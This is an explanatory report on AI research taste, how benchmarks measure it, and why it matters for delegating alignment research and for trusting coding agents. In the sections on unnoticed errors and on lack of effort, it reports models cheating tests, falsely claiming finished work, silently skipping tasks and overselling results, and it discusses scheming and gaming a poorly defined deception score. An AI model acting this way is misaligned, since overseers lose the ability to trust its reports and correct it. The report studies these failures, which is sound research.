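# Whether AI systems have stable research taste, and why it matters for delegating alignment research

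## What is research taste, and what would it mean for it to be stable?

Research taste is judgement about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run, what the results show and when to stop. It differs from the skill of doing the work, which in computer science mostly means writing, debugging and running code. Research taste has drawn new attention because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of that work, and somebody still has to decide what is worth doing.

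A decision by the machine-learning researcher John Schulman shows how research taste differs from programming skill. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, Schulman (2020) recalls setting out as a doctoral student to make a simulated robot learn to run through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. He could use Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each possible action will bring and picks the best, or policy-gradient methods, which adjust the program's behaviour directly to raise the reward. While he was getting his first results with policy gradients, DeepMind showed a form of Q-learning playing Atari video games, and many researchers rushed to improve on it. Schulman had already explored Q-learning and concluded that it was poorly suited to locomotion, so he stayed with policy gradients. He went on to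 get the robot running and to develop the algorithms for which he is now best known. A good programmer could have implemented either kind of algorithm, but choosing between them took more than programming skill.

The AI systems in this report are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write prose and code. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a literature search, that works through a task over many steps. Most of the tests use models from three families: Claude, from Anthropic, whose most capable lines are called Opus, Fable and Mythos; GPT, from OpenAI; and Gemini, from Google. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time.

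### Four kinds of decision

Researchers disagree about how much "research taste" covers. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) takes it to mean, roughly, the ability to choose good problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Two rules for good research taste* adds deciding when to give up on an approach. The broader sense is more useful for judging AI systems, because an agent that starts from a good problem can still waste months of computing time on it.

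Advice about choosing problems goes back at least to the mathematician Richard Hamming, who argued in his 1986 lecture *You and Your Research* that people who avoid important problems are unlikely to do important work. Schulman ranks the choice of problem above raw technical skill, and thinks working on unimportant problems is the main reason some very clever, hard-working people never do great research. He suggests asking at the outset whether the potential gain is 10% or tenfold.

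*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Ethan Perez, 2024) gives rough weights to what makes a good collaborator, with 70% for getting ideas to work quickly and only 20% for driving the project's direction. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend.) However, Perez often sets the direction for junior collaborators, and the 70% includes a good deal of taste, such as devising a minimal experiment, working out why something fails and predicting which fix will help. Skill and taste are easier to separate in theory than in practice, which makes it hard to measure one without the other. Jaffe and Sherburn address this by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test acts as a "Researcher" that may only describe experiments and read reports, while a "Coder", which is the same for every model tested, writes and runs the code.

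Perez's ideal in experiment design is "running the right version of an experiment the first time". The right version is usually the one that takes the least time and effort among those that would change the researcher's mind. Perez starts with ten to a hundred messages to a chatbot, moves on to prompts with worked examples, and leaves reinforcement learning for last because it is slow and needs complicated code. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) says the result of a useful small experiment should be hard to guess beforehand, but the researcher's own forecast of it should be good enough to guide a decision. These conditions conflict a little, because a researcher who could predict every result would have no reason to run experiments.

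Researchers can misinterpret good data by missing a real pattern. Perez describes a project on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its safety training should prevent. The attack's success rate followed a regular mathematical law as the attacker used more computing power, but the team could see this only when they plotted the negative logarithm of the rate, with both axes on logarithmic scales. Researchers can also see a pattern in noise. If two training runs that differ only in their random starting values finish two points apart, a one-point gain from a new method is not evidence that the method is better.

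Research taste also includes knowing when to drop a failing idea. Schulman points out that a sound idea can show no promise because one detail is wrong, while other ideas will fail no matter how much work goes into them. The two look alike from the outside. Schulman finds that researchers more often switch too soon than too late, while Olah warns about people who fell into a problem by circumstance and can't leave it because of the effort they have already put in. They can both be right, because Schulman is describing researchers who leave a project midway for a newer idea, and Olah is describing people who stay on the same problem for their whole careers. Olah suggests taking a week or two, every year or two, to list the most promising directions and ask which one to choose if starting from scratch.

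### What counts as a right answer

It takes months to find out whether a research idea was good, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year, as Olah observes. Anyone who tests an AI system's taste faces the same shortage of feedback. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems) needs a ground truth against which to mark each judgement right or wrong. Research taste has three candidate ground truths, none of them very satisfactory.

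The most direct way to measure research taste is to test ideas and see whether they work. Kanke has agents read a recent paper, propose five small experiments, state the probability that each will pass a threshold they set themselves, and rank the five. A separate agent then attempts all five. Including the low-ranked ones matters because in ordinary research nobody finds out what the rejected experiments would have shown. Jaffe and Sherburn also score by outcome, and express the result as a compute multiplier, which is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing time the researcher needs.

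Outcomes provide strong evidence, but only about a narrow kind of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that need only one graphics processor and that a program can score with little noise, typically in under ten minutes. As they acknowledge, frontier research rarely offers such a clean signal, and researchers usually have to build their own imperfect measure of progress. Their benchmark also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the choice of problem. Even when an outcome is measured cleanly, whether it counts as a success depends on the chosen threshold, so a six-point improvement passes if the threshold is five points but fails if it is eight.

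When there is no outcome to check, expert preference can be used instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) do this for AI safety research, which covers misuse as well as alignment. No current test can score a forecast of the risks from future AI systems, and finding out whether a model is deceptive means attributing beliefs and intentions to it, which is contentious. So they asked experienced researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. The result is a set of pairwise comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two proposals, so guessing scores 50%.

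Experts disagree, sometimes over whether a technique would work and sometimes because one of them misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only preferences that the experts held with strong confidence, and only pairs at least two points apart. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it removes the closely matched pairs, where a project leader might most want advice, and leaves just 92 pairs. With so few, the 95% confidence interval around a model's score (the range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies) extends roughly ten percentage points either way.

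Experts can agree and still be wrong. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared reviews of the same research ideas before and after researchers carried them out. Reviewers who saw only the written idea often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see results, paid more attention to experimental rigour, and found weaknesses the earlier reviews had missed. An AI system that perfectly matched the first group's judgements would also be too optimistic about untested methods.

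The remaining candidate is what the field later publishes. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has agents write proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025, then compares these with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The weakness is that a proposal may be a good direction even if nobody has taken it yet, so Zhong and colleagues also send proposals to experts who do not know which ones came from a machine.

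Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citations instead, and offer a formal definition. Write cₜ(p) for the citations that a paper p gains during the t-th year after it comes out. The paper's impact is the sum of the expected numbers over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Tong and colleagues define research taste as the ability to judge papers and to propose ideas. They measure a system's judgment by the probability that it picks the higher-impact paper from two in the same field and period, and its ability to propose ideas by the expected impact of those ideas. In practice, they have to estimate impact from the citations that papers have collected so far.

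They defend the choice by appealing to David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and to Immanuel Kant, who tied taste to a shared sense that takes account of how others would judge. But anyone who publishes can cite a paper, whether or not they would qualify as one of Hume's judges, and some cite a paper to refute it. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, add that citations partly reflect the authors' visibility and the venue's prestige. Citations also take years to build up, and by then a model's training text may include the paper and evidence of its reputation.

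### Five senses of stability

Judgement is stable when it does not change with things that should not matter, such as the order of the options. In one of Trehan and Chopra's test questions, a model reads about a project that trained agents to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers, then chooses between two next steps for the project. One option, which the project's own authors recommended, is to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as following citations from paper to paper. The other, which comes from a similar paper, is to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. Each model answers twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time. Trehan and Chopra call the result author alignment if the model picks the authors' direction both times, stable divergence if it picks the other one both times, and unstable choice if it switches.

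A coin-flipper would produce these in proportions of a quarter, a quarter and a half. A judge who always picked the first option would be unstable on every pair. But on a test that showed each pair once in random order, both would score about 50%, so the test couldn't tell them apart.

Stability across repeated runs and wordings is a separate matter. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Trehan and Chopra minimized the randomness and took one answer per question, so they did not measure this variation. They did vary the wording. One version dropped the line that assigns the model the role of research assistant, and another asked which direction the original researchers would be more likely to choose. A model that changes its answer in the latter version may still be stable, because predicting someone else's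 choice is a different task from making its own.

A judge's preferences should also be consistent, so someone who prefers project A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Baig and colleagues make a similar check possible by having a model compare two proposals side by side and also score each one alone. If the model gives the first proposal a 4 and the second a 3 but prefers the second in the direct comparison, it has contradicted itself. There may be a good reason for this, since a direct comparison can reveal a flaw that is hard to see in isolation, but frequent reversals would make the scores useless for ranking a long list of proposals.

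Over a long project, the standard of evidence should stay the same while the plan changes as results come in. This makes drift hard to spot, because an agent that changes course may have learned something or may have lowered its standard after two hundred hours of work. Schulman's safeguard is to keep a daily notebook, review it every week or two, and look back over several months for half-finished projects that were dropped for a newer idea. With an AI system, one can also give the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model and see whether it reaches the same decision. Kanke uses fresh copies in a related way, to test whether an agent's own reading and searching improved its forecasts.

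Stability across fields is more demanding than the other senses of stability, because the answers should change with the field while the quality of the judgement stays the same. Human taste often fails to transfer in this way. Tong and colleagues note that even experienced researchers specialise in a few areas as the burden of knowledge grows, and they test their own trained judge on fields absent from its training. In *How I select alignment research projects* (Perez, Sleight and Balesni, 2024), Perez says that a habit of running many quick experiments works well for questions one can put to a chatbot and less well elsewhere. In research on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it, the uncertainty may be about what is worth demonstrating, which no experiment can settle. One of Perez's colleagues spent a week just thinking about that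 question.

### Stable judgement can be bad judgement

Garriga-Alonso's own history is a good example of research taste that was stable but possibly wrong. As a young researcher, Garriga-Alonso admired methods with deep mathematical justification and spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning, which tracks probabilities over many possible models, whereas ordinary training settles on one. This preference was firm and reasoned, but Garriga-Alonso eventually concluded that the approach would never work. Other researchers still pursue it and would disagree. If Garriga-Alonso is right, though, rewording the question or reordering the options would not have exposed the mistake.

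Random errors and consistent errors call for different remedies. If a judge is right 60% of the time on any given question, and the errors vary independently from one answer to the next, the majority of 101 answers will be right about 98% of the time. Repetition doesn't help a judge who makes the same error every time. Models fall in between, because their errors on repeated tries tend to be similar.

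Instability is also easier to detect than error. People can detect instability by asking just a second question, but they need a ground truth to detect error. Hard-to-verify tasks lack one, since only expert judgement or the passage of years can assess their results. Stable divergence in Trehan and Chopra's sense is therefore ambiguous. A model that keeps rejecting their direction may have better or worse taste than they do, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

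## Why does delegating alignment research depend on research taste?

Delegating research to an AI system means letting it make research decisions that people will not check one by one. The argument for delegating alignment research is that AI capabilities may advance faster than human researchers can work out how to keep AI systems safe, and AI labour could close the gap. The argument that this is unsafe without good research taste is that much of the research is hard to verify, so if the AI systems choose or judge directions badly, their errors may go unnoticed until they do harm.

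### Could AI labour keep safety research in step?

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI systems speed up research on making AI more capable, and another in which they speed up research on making it safe. Carlsmith worries that the capabilities loop will accelerate rapidly while safety research still depends on a small number of comparatively slow people.

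Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives some evidence that capabilities work is speeding up. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Safety researchers also write code and run experiments, so these figures don't show that safety research is falling behind. It would fall behind only if AI helped capabilities research more.

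To close such a gap, Carlsmith wants to build an AI system that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building this system should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. So if human researchers could solve the whole problem unaided, they could also build the expert-level system first and use it to help with the rest. That is a good reason to aim for the expert-level system, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one, or that there would be enough time and computing power to use it well.

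More limited systems could also help. In a discussion of Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), one commenter guessed that AI systems able to carry out week-long machine-learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could speed up safety work five to ten times. Another objected that this would require over 90% of the work to consist of such tasks. If AI makes a share f of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A fivefold speedup requires f to be 80%, and a tenfold speedup requires 90%, before counting the time people spend explaining tasks and fixing mistakes. If researchers spend half their time deciding what to try and what the results mean, making the other half instantaneous would only double their pace, and any larger speedup would require delegating some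 of that judgement.

### Which research can people check?

People can evaluate research by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a physicist can read a string theory textbook and follow its claims, while someone else might go by professors' reputations and the quality of the peer review. Most evaluation mixes the two. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague who hands over results was trying to get them right. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they have to examine its output more closely.

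How well people can evaluate research depends on the field, and Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In "number go up" work, a researcher looks at whether a clear measure improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was informative or a hypothesis fits the data, but further experiments or mathematics can help settle them. Conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, has neither kind of check when people need to evaluate it, so they can only think about it and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

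Much alignment research is empirical in this sense. For instance, researchers can fine-tune a model on insecure code and find that it starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Their subject is also easier to study than most scientists' because they can inspect a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed. Conceptual alignment research includes working out how an AI system might become dangerous, comparing strategies that nobody can test yet, and deciding whether the evidence shows that a system is safe. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part and more worried about the conceptual part, because experts in conceptual fields have a long record of disagreeing. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) adds a third type, direct alignment work, such as preparing training data to make a particular system more aligned. A subtly misaligned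 AI could do different amounts of damage in each type of work.

Capabilities research is usually said to have clearer feedback than alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A capabilities researcher trains a model, runs a benchmark and adjusts the training. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would misbehave when it could do serious harm, but can't safely find out by giving it the opportunity. Alignment researchers therefore have to study proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about how a powerful model would behave in that situation.

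This difference between alignment and capabilities research is one of degree. Capabilities researchers also have to interpret odd results and decide which experiments deserve scarce computing time, and progress on some alignment problems can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten such problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their AI agents found better remedies than 28 experienced researchers did. But a benchmark for a known failure measures only that failure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which introduces the same study, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

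The consequences of a mistake also differ. A developer that ruins a training run by following bad advice loses some money and tries again, but it may not get a second attempt if the advice leads it to release a dangerous system.

Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research will eventually make conceptual research easier to check. Researchers could hold back recent string theory results from a model's training data, then see which methods let physicists from other specialties use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them. Both experiments are sensible, although people can only plant the kinds of mistake they already know about. Carlsmith also suspects that building an expert-level AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances. Even so, people would have to combine the evidence and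 decide whether that researcher is safe to use. Carlsmith counts this as partly conceptual work, so people face the hardest judgement when they are deciding whether to delegate.

### How could errors go unnoticed?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if every AI system involved does what it was asked and none is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. In the programme they imagine, each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is reassuring, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors.

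Producing such an estimate involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, but people can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is also systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on two such tasks: judging what proxies show about alignment and combining many uncertain findings. A third, which they add in a footnote, is steering a body of research. This takes research taste on the scale of a whole field, because it includes deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough.

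Combining findings is hard because they can share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, all of which assume the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of scheming was estimated at 50% beforehand, and that each paper, taken alone, doubles the odds that the agent is safe. If the papers are treated as independent, together they raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are uninformative and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then about 5%, around fifty times higher, even though each paper's reasoning is sound given the theory. After two or three papers, an agent with good research taste would have noticed that testing the theory was more useful than gathering more evidence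 that relied on it.

Human researchers make this kind of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that AI mistakes will be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, whereas human researchers' blind spots differ at least somewhat. AI agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents may produce more research than anyone can read carefully, and eventually some of it may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

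The evidence for all this is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues report that when developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Those rates are high, but they include only misbehaviour that somebody detected. Measuring how much goes undetected would require planting errors in a body of research and counting how many survive review, as Bowkis and colleagues propose.

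Other sciences have recovered from plenty of bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light waves, and the idea was abandoned after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore also have to explain why alignment should be worse off. They argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to learn from a mistake, because a falsely reassuring assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system. Misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, as they acknowledge, so trial and error still works to some extent. Their argument applies most strongly to later systems whose failures might be both well hidden and severe.

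### Garbage in, garbage out

Clymer attributes a more basic objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two long-standing critics of plans to automate alignment research. The objection is that people want AI systems to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a system trained by rewarding research that looks good to them will learn to repeat their misconceptions convincingly.

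*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) illustrates the problem with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. A client this ignorant can't tell a real expert from a confident impostor, and may not realise that the finished work is wrong. A client who doesn't notice a failure can't correct it on the next attempt. Wentworth recommends that people who want to outsource alignment research learn more about alignment. Partial knowledge helps, since a client who understands a little more will catch a few more mistakes.

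A commenter on Wentworth's essay gives the standard answer, that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. This is clearly true of mathematical proofs and programs with good tests, but less true of conceptual arguments. Clymer recalls that in 2021 people were confused about whether Yudkowsky or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was right about how abruptly AI would take off. Both made reasonable points, and reading them did not settle the question.

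Clymer proposes grading how an AI system reaches its conclusions instead of whether the grader agrees with them. Developers would give agents research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment. They would then reward the agents for identifying important uncertainties and changing their views sensibly in response to evidence. To check that the training worked, they could withhold everything published after 2020 and see whether the agents made better forecasts than people or rediscovered important results. They could then put a hard question, such as whether to release a model, to several agents trained in slightly different ways, which would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate before answering. Clymer expects this to produce better conclusions than people would otherwise reach, but not perfect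 advice.

This answer defeats the strongest version of the objection. A supervisor can recognise careful reasoning about a question without knowing the answer, so a student can end up knowing more than the supervisor, and human research depends on this. But the student also has to keep reasoning carefully when the supervisor can no longer follow the work. Clymer concedes that the plan fails if the agents are "egregiously misaligned", for instance if they aim for human approval and only appear to seek the truth.

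The plan also has trouble with lesser faults. A critic in the discussion says that "slop", the usual word for poor AI research, means work with flaws so subtle that it is hard to tell from good work. Clymer replies that agents trained to look for subtle flaws will find them, to the extent that people can identify the agents' subtle mistakes. This reply doesn't cover the mistakes people can't identify, which were the reason for the objection.

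The test on withheld research has a similar limit. It can show whether an agent rediscovers results that the field came to accept, but fields tend to agree first on results that are easy to check, so an agent with poor conceptual judgement could pass by being good at empirical work. Clymer's proposal is a reasonable way to train and screen AI researchers, but it gives only weak grounds for trusting them on questions whose answers nobody can check.

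### Failing to try and judging badly

An AI system can produce poor research because it isn't really trying or because it tries but has poor judgement. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, is mostly about lack of effort. Greenblatt worked with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long and difficult tasks, and found that they oversold their results and stopped early. On a small project that involved reproducing a published paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Since it could recognise the omissions, inability doesn't fully explain them.

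The problem was worst on tasks that are hard to check. On conceptual and writing tasks, the models seemed to Greenblatt to be barely trying, and he suspects that training rewarded work for looking finished when graders could not easily tell whether it was. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like these, but thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree. These are one researcher's impressions of models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he often pushed them to their limits.

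In a 2026 comment on the same distinction, Wei Dai suggests that honest mistakes may be the more serious danger. People notice when an AI system cuts corners because it does so even on fairly easy tasks. If developers fix this, the system will seem well aligned but may still be unable to solve hard alignment problems, producing wrong answers that look right both to people and to itself. Clearer instructions or a request to check the work can help with a lazy agent, but they do much less for a diligent agent that believes in a bad plan. Its diligence may also make the plan more convincing.

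The distinction also affects how to read tests of research taste. A model that barely tries when comparing two proposals may have better judgement than its low score suggests. A model that tries hard in a short test, where it knows somebody will mark the answer, may judge less carefully in the middle of a long project. A test result is evidence about delegation only if the model would make a similar effort on delegated work.

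### What a weaker judge costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much the quality of judgement matters when good ideas are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 100 research proposals are valuable. A judge who passes 80% of the valuable ones and 20% of the rest will shortlist 8 valuable proposals and 18 others, so 31% of the shortlist is valuable. A judge who passes 60% of the valuable ones and 40% of the rest will shortlist 6 valuable proposals and 36 others, so only 14% is valuable, compared with 10% if proposals were picked at random.

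These judges would score 80% and 60% at telling a valuable proposal from one of the others, if they guessed whenever they would pass both or reject both. Guessing every time would score 50%, and a judge that scores 60% is of very little use for filtering a long list.

The harm done by a weaker judge depends on whether anyone can check the results. If a program can score each project, the team with the weaker judge runs 42 projects to find 6 good ones, when a better judge would have let it run 26 and find 8. The team wastes computing time and misses good ideas, but it knows which projects worked. If nobody can tell which projects worked, the team may build on any of the 36 weak projects as well as the 6 good ones.

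A second reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose a human reviews the better judge's shortlist and also passes 80% of valuable proposals and 20% of the rest. If the human's errors are independent of the judge's, about 6.4 valuable proposals and 3.6 others will remain on average, raising the valuable share from 31% to 64%. If the human makes exactly the same errors as the judge, the share stays at 31%. An AI judge trained on human approval could come close to sharing all of the human reviewer's errors.

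Good judgement becomes more valuable when ideas are easy to generate. If an AI system adds 900 worthless proposals to the original 100, the better judge will shortlist 8 valuable proposals and 198 others, so the valuable share of the shortlist falls to 4%. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, similarly expects the returns to senior human researchers with good taste to rise sharply as the cost of carrying out research falls.

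### Could people keep the judgement for themselves?

Anthropic agrees that research taste is a human advantage for now, but in *When AI builds itself* it doubts that AI systems need much of it to speed up AI development. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude already excels at this. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, people could set directions and leave the rest to Claude, so each person could steer far more work than before.

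This is persuasive for capabilities research, where people can usually see what breaks. In alignment, a failure may be hard to see or too dangerous to wait for. If Anthropic is right about capabilities research and Carlsmith is right about conceptual alignment research, then AI systems with poor taste would speed up capabilities much more than alignment, widening the gap that AI labour was supposed to close.

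People could still delegate the measurable part of alignment research and do the rest themselves. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) suggests giving AI systems safety tasks with a numerical result that anyone can check, such as making a small model harder to manipulate. Human researchers would decide which measures are worth improving and have more time to design new ones and study possible threats. This requires much less trust in an AI system's taste, if the measure is hard to cheat.

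Reserving every important judgement for people is more difficult. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Lower-level work also involves research decisions. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that probes another model for bad behaviour. It has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test, how to interpret what the model did and what to report. Many of these choices will make little difference, but a person who sees only the report cannot easily tell which ones mattered.

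Africa places the bottleneck earlier, in turning vague concerns into precise questions. For example, researchers worry about "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in order to hide other aims. To test for it, they need a definition precise enough to build an experiment on, and confidence that the experiment measures what they were worried about. Researchers on three of the five agendas Africa considered explicitly reported that they hadn't yet found the right precise questions. An AI system can suggest twenty definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the concern. In March 2026, Africa expected AI assistance to make this work perhaps twice as productive, with no larger change within 18 months. Africa based this forecast on conversations and experience, and knew of no good benchmark for this skill.

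Africa lists formalising a concern separately from strategic judgement about which directions to pursue. The two overlap if research taste is defined broadly, because the choice of definition for a concern determines what an experiment can show. That choice also determines what is safe to delegate. If a capable agent were given a score based on a poor definition of deception, it could keep improving the score while the models it trained continued to deceive people in ways the definition left out.

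## How reliable is the judgement of coding agents in software engineering?

Software engineers already let AI systems make many decisions without checking each one, and they can often find out within minutes whether the resulting program works. If AI judgement is reliable anywhere, it should be reliable in software engineering. In 2026, coding agents were very good at reaching goals that a test could confirm, but less reliable at deciding how much to change, designing code that somebody would later have to extend, and telling whether a job was finished.

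### How a coding agent works

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can read and change a project's files and run commands. Suppose a user asks it to fix an export button that does nothing. The agent searches the project for the code behind the button, reads it and plans a fix. It edits one or more files, runs the program or its tests, and reads the output. If something fails, the error message becomes part of the model's input, and the agent revises its edit and tries again. This repeats until the model writes a closing report instead of taking another action.

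Coding agents need judgement from the start, because few requests settle every detail. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions. In one session, a developer who asked for pagination wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled. Agents also have to make design choices, such as whether to patch a faulty line or reorganise the code around it. They have to leave out changes the user didn't ask for and decide when they have enough evidence to stop. These decisions resemble designing an experiment, interpreting the results and knowing when to give up, although in coding the user has usually chosen the problem.

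### Anthropic's experience with Claude

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of new code, counting the lines that went into production and that it could attribute to Claude. This is probably an underestimate, because the attribution misses some lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. But the figure measures only who wrote the code, and engineers still direct and review the work. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

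A better measure of judgement is how often Claude succeeds without correction. Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions by difficulty, and the hardest category covers open-ended, poorly specified problems whose solution the engineer can't describe in advance. In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude also graded the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted and needed no correction. The grader may share the agent's blind spots, and a session still counts as a success if someone finds a bug a month later. These flaws would inflate the 76% more than the rise, so Claude probably did improve a lot, although engineers may also have changed which problems they gave it.

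One of these open-ended problems began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

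Claude changed one setting at a time and reproduced the fault before declaring it solved, which is good experimental practice. The conditions were also unusually good for it. Each trial either crashed or didn't, so Claude could rule out a wrong guess immediately, and nobody had to decide whether the problem was worth solving.

It is harder to measure whether other engineers can understand and extend Claude's code. Anthropic relies on the opinions of its staff, who don't all agree. Many believe Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. They know the code well, but they work for the company that sells Claude.

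Claude now also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic tried this reviewer on old changes, it spotted about one in three of the bugs that had led to incidents on the claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third of them is valuable, but Claude would have missed the other two thirds too.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify, as it is when finding security vulnerabilities or making a program faster. They could also recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code,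 a task that can be checked by comparing the copy's behaviour with the original's. METR found the agents significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement or anticipating an adversary.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's 76%, because an open-ended task can still be easy to verify. The engineer with the crashing jobs did not know what the solution would look like, but could tell it worked as soon as the jobs stopped crashing.

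### Would maintainers accept the code?

A program can pass its tests even if nobody would want to keep it. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. It counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such a project, to review 296 solutions by agents without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted.

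The maintainers approved only 68% of those human solutions. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests. Some rejected solutions only ignored the project's style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are also more than a year old.

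Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a mid-2026 benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what work they would accept. On the hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to Tech Stackups' *FrontierCode*. Cognition sells a coding agent, and scores on a deliberately difficult tier are weak evidence of how agents perform in everyday work.

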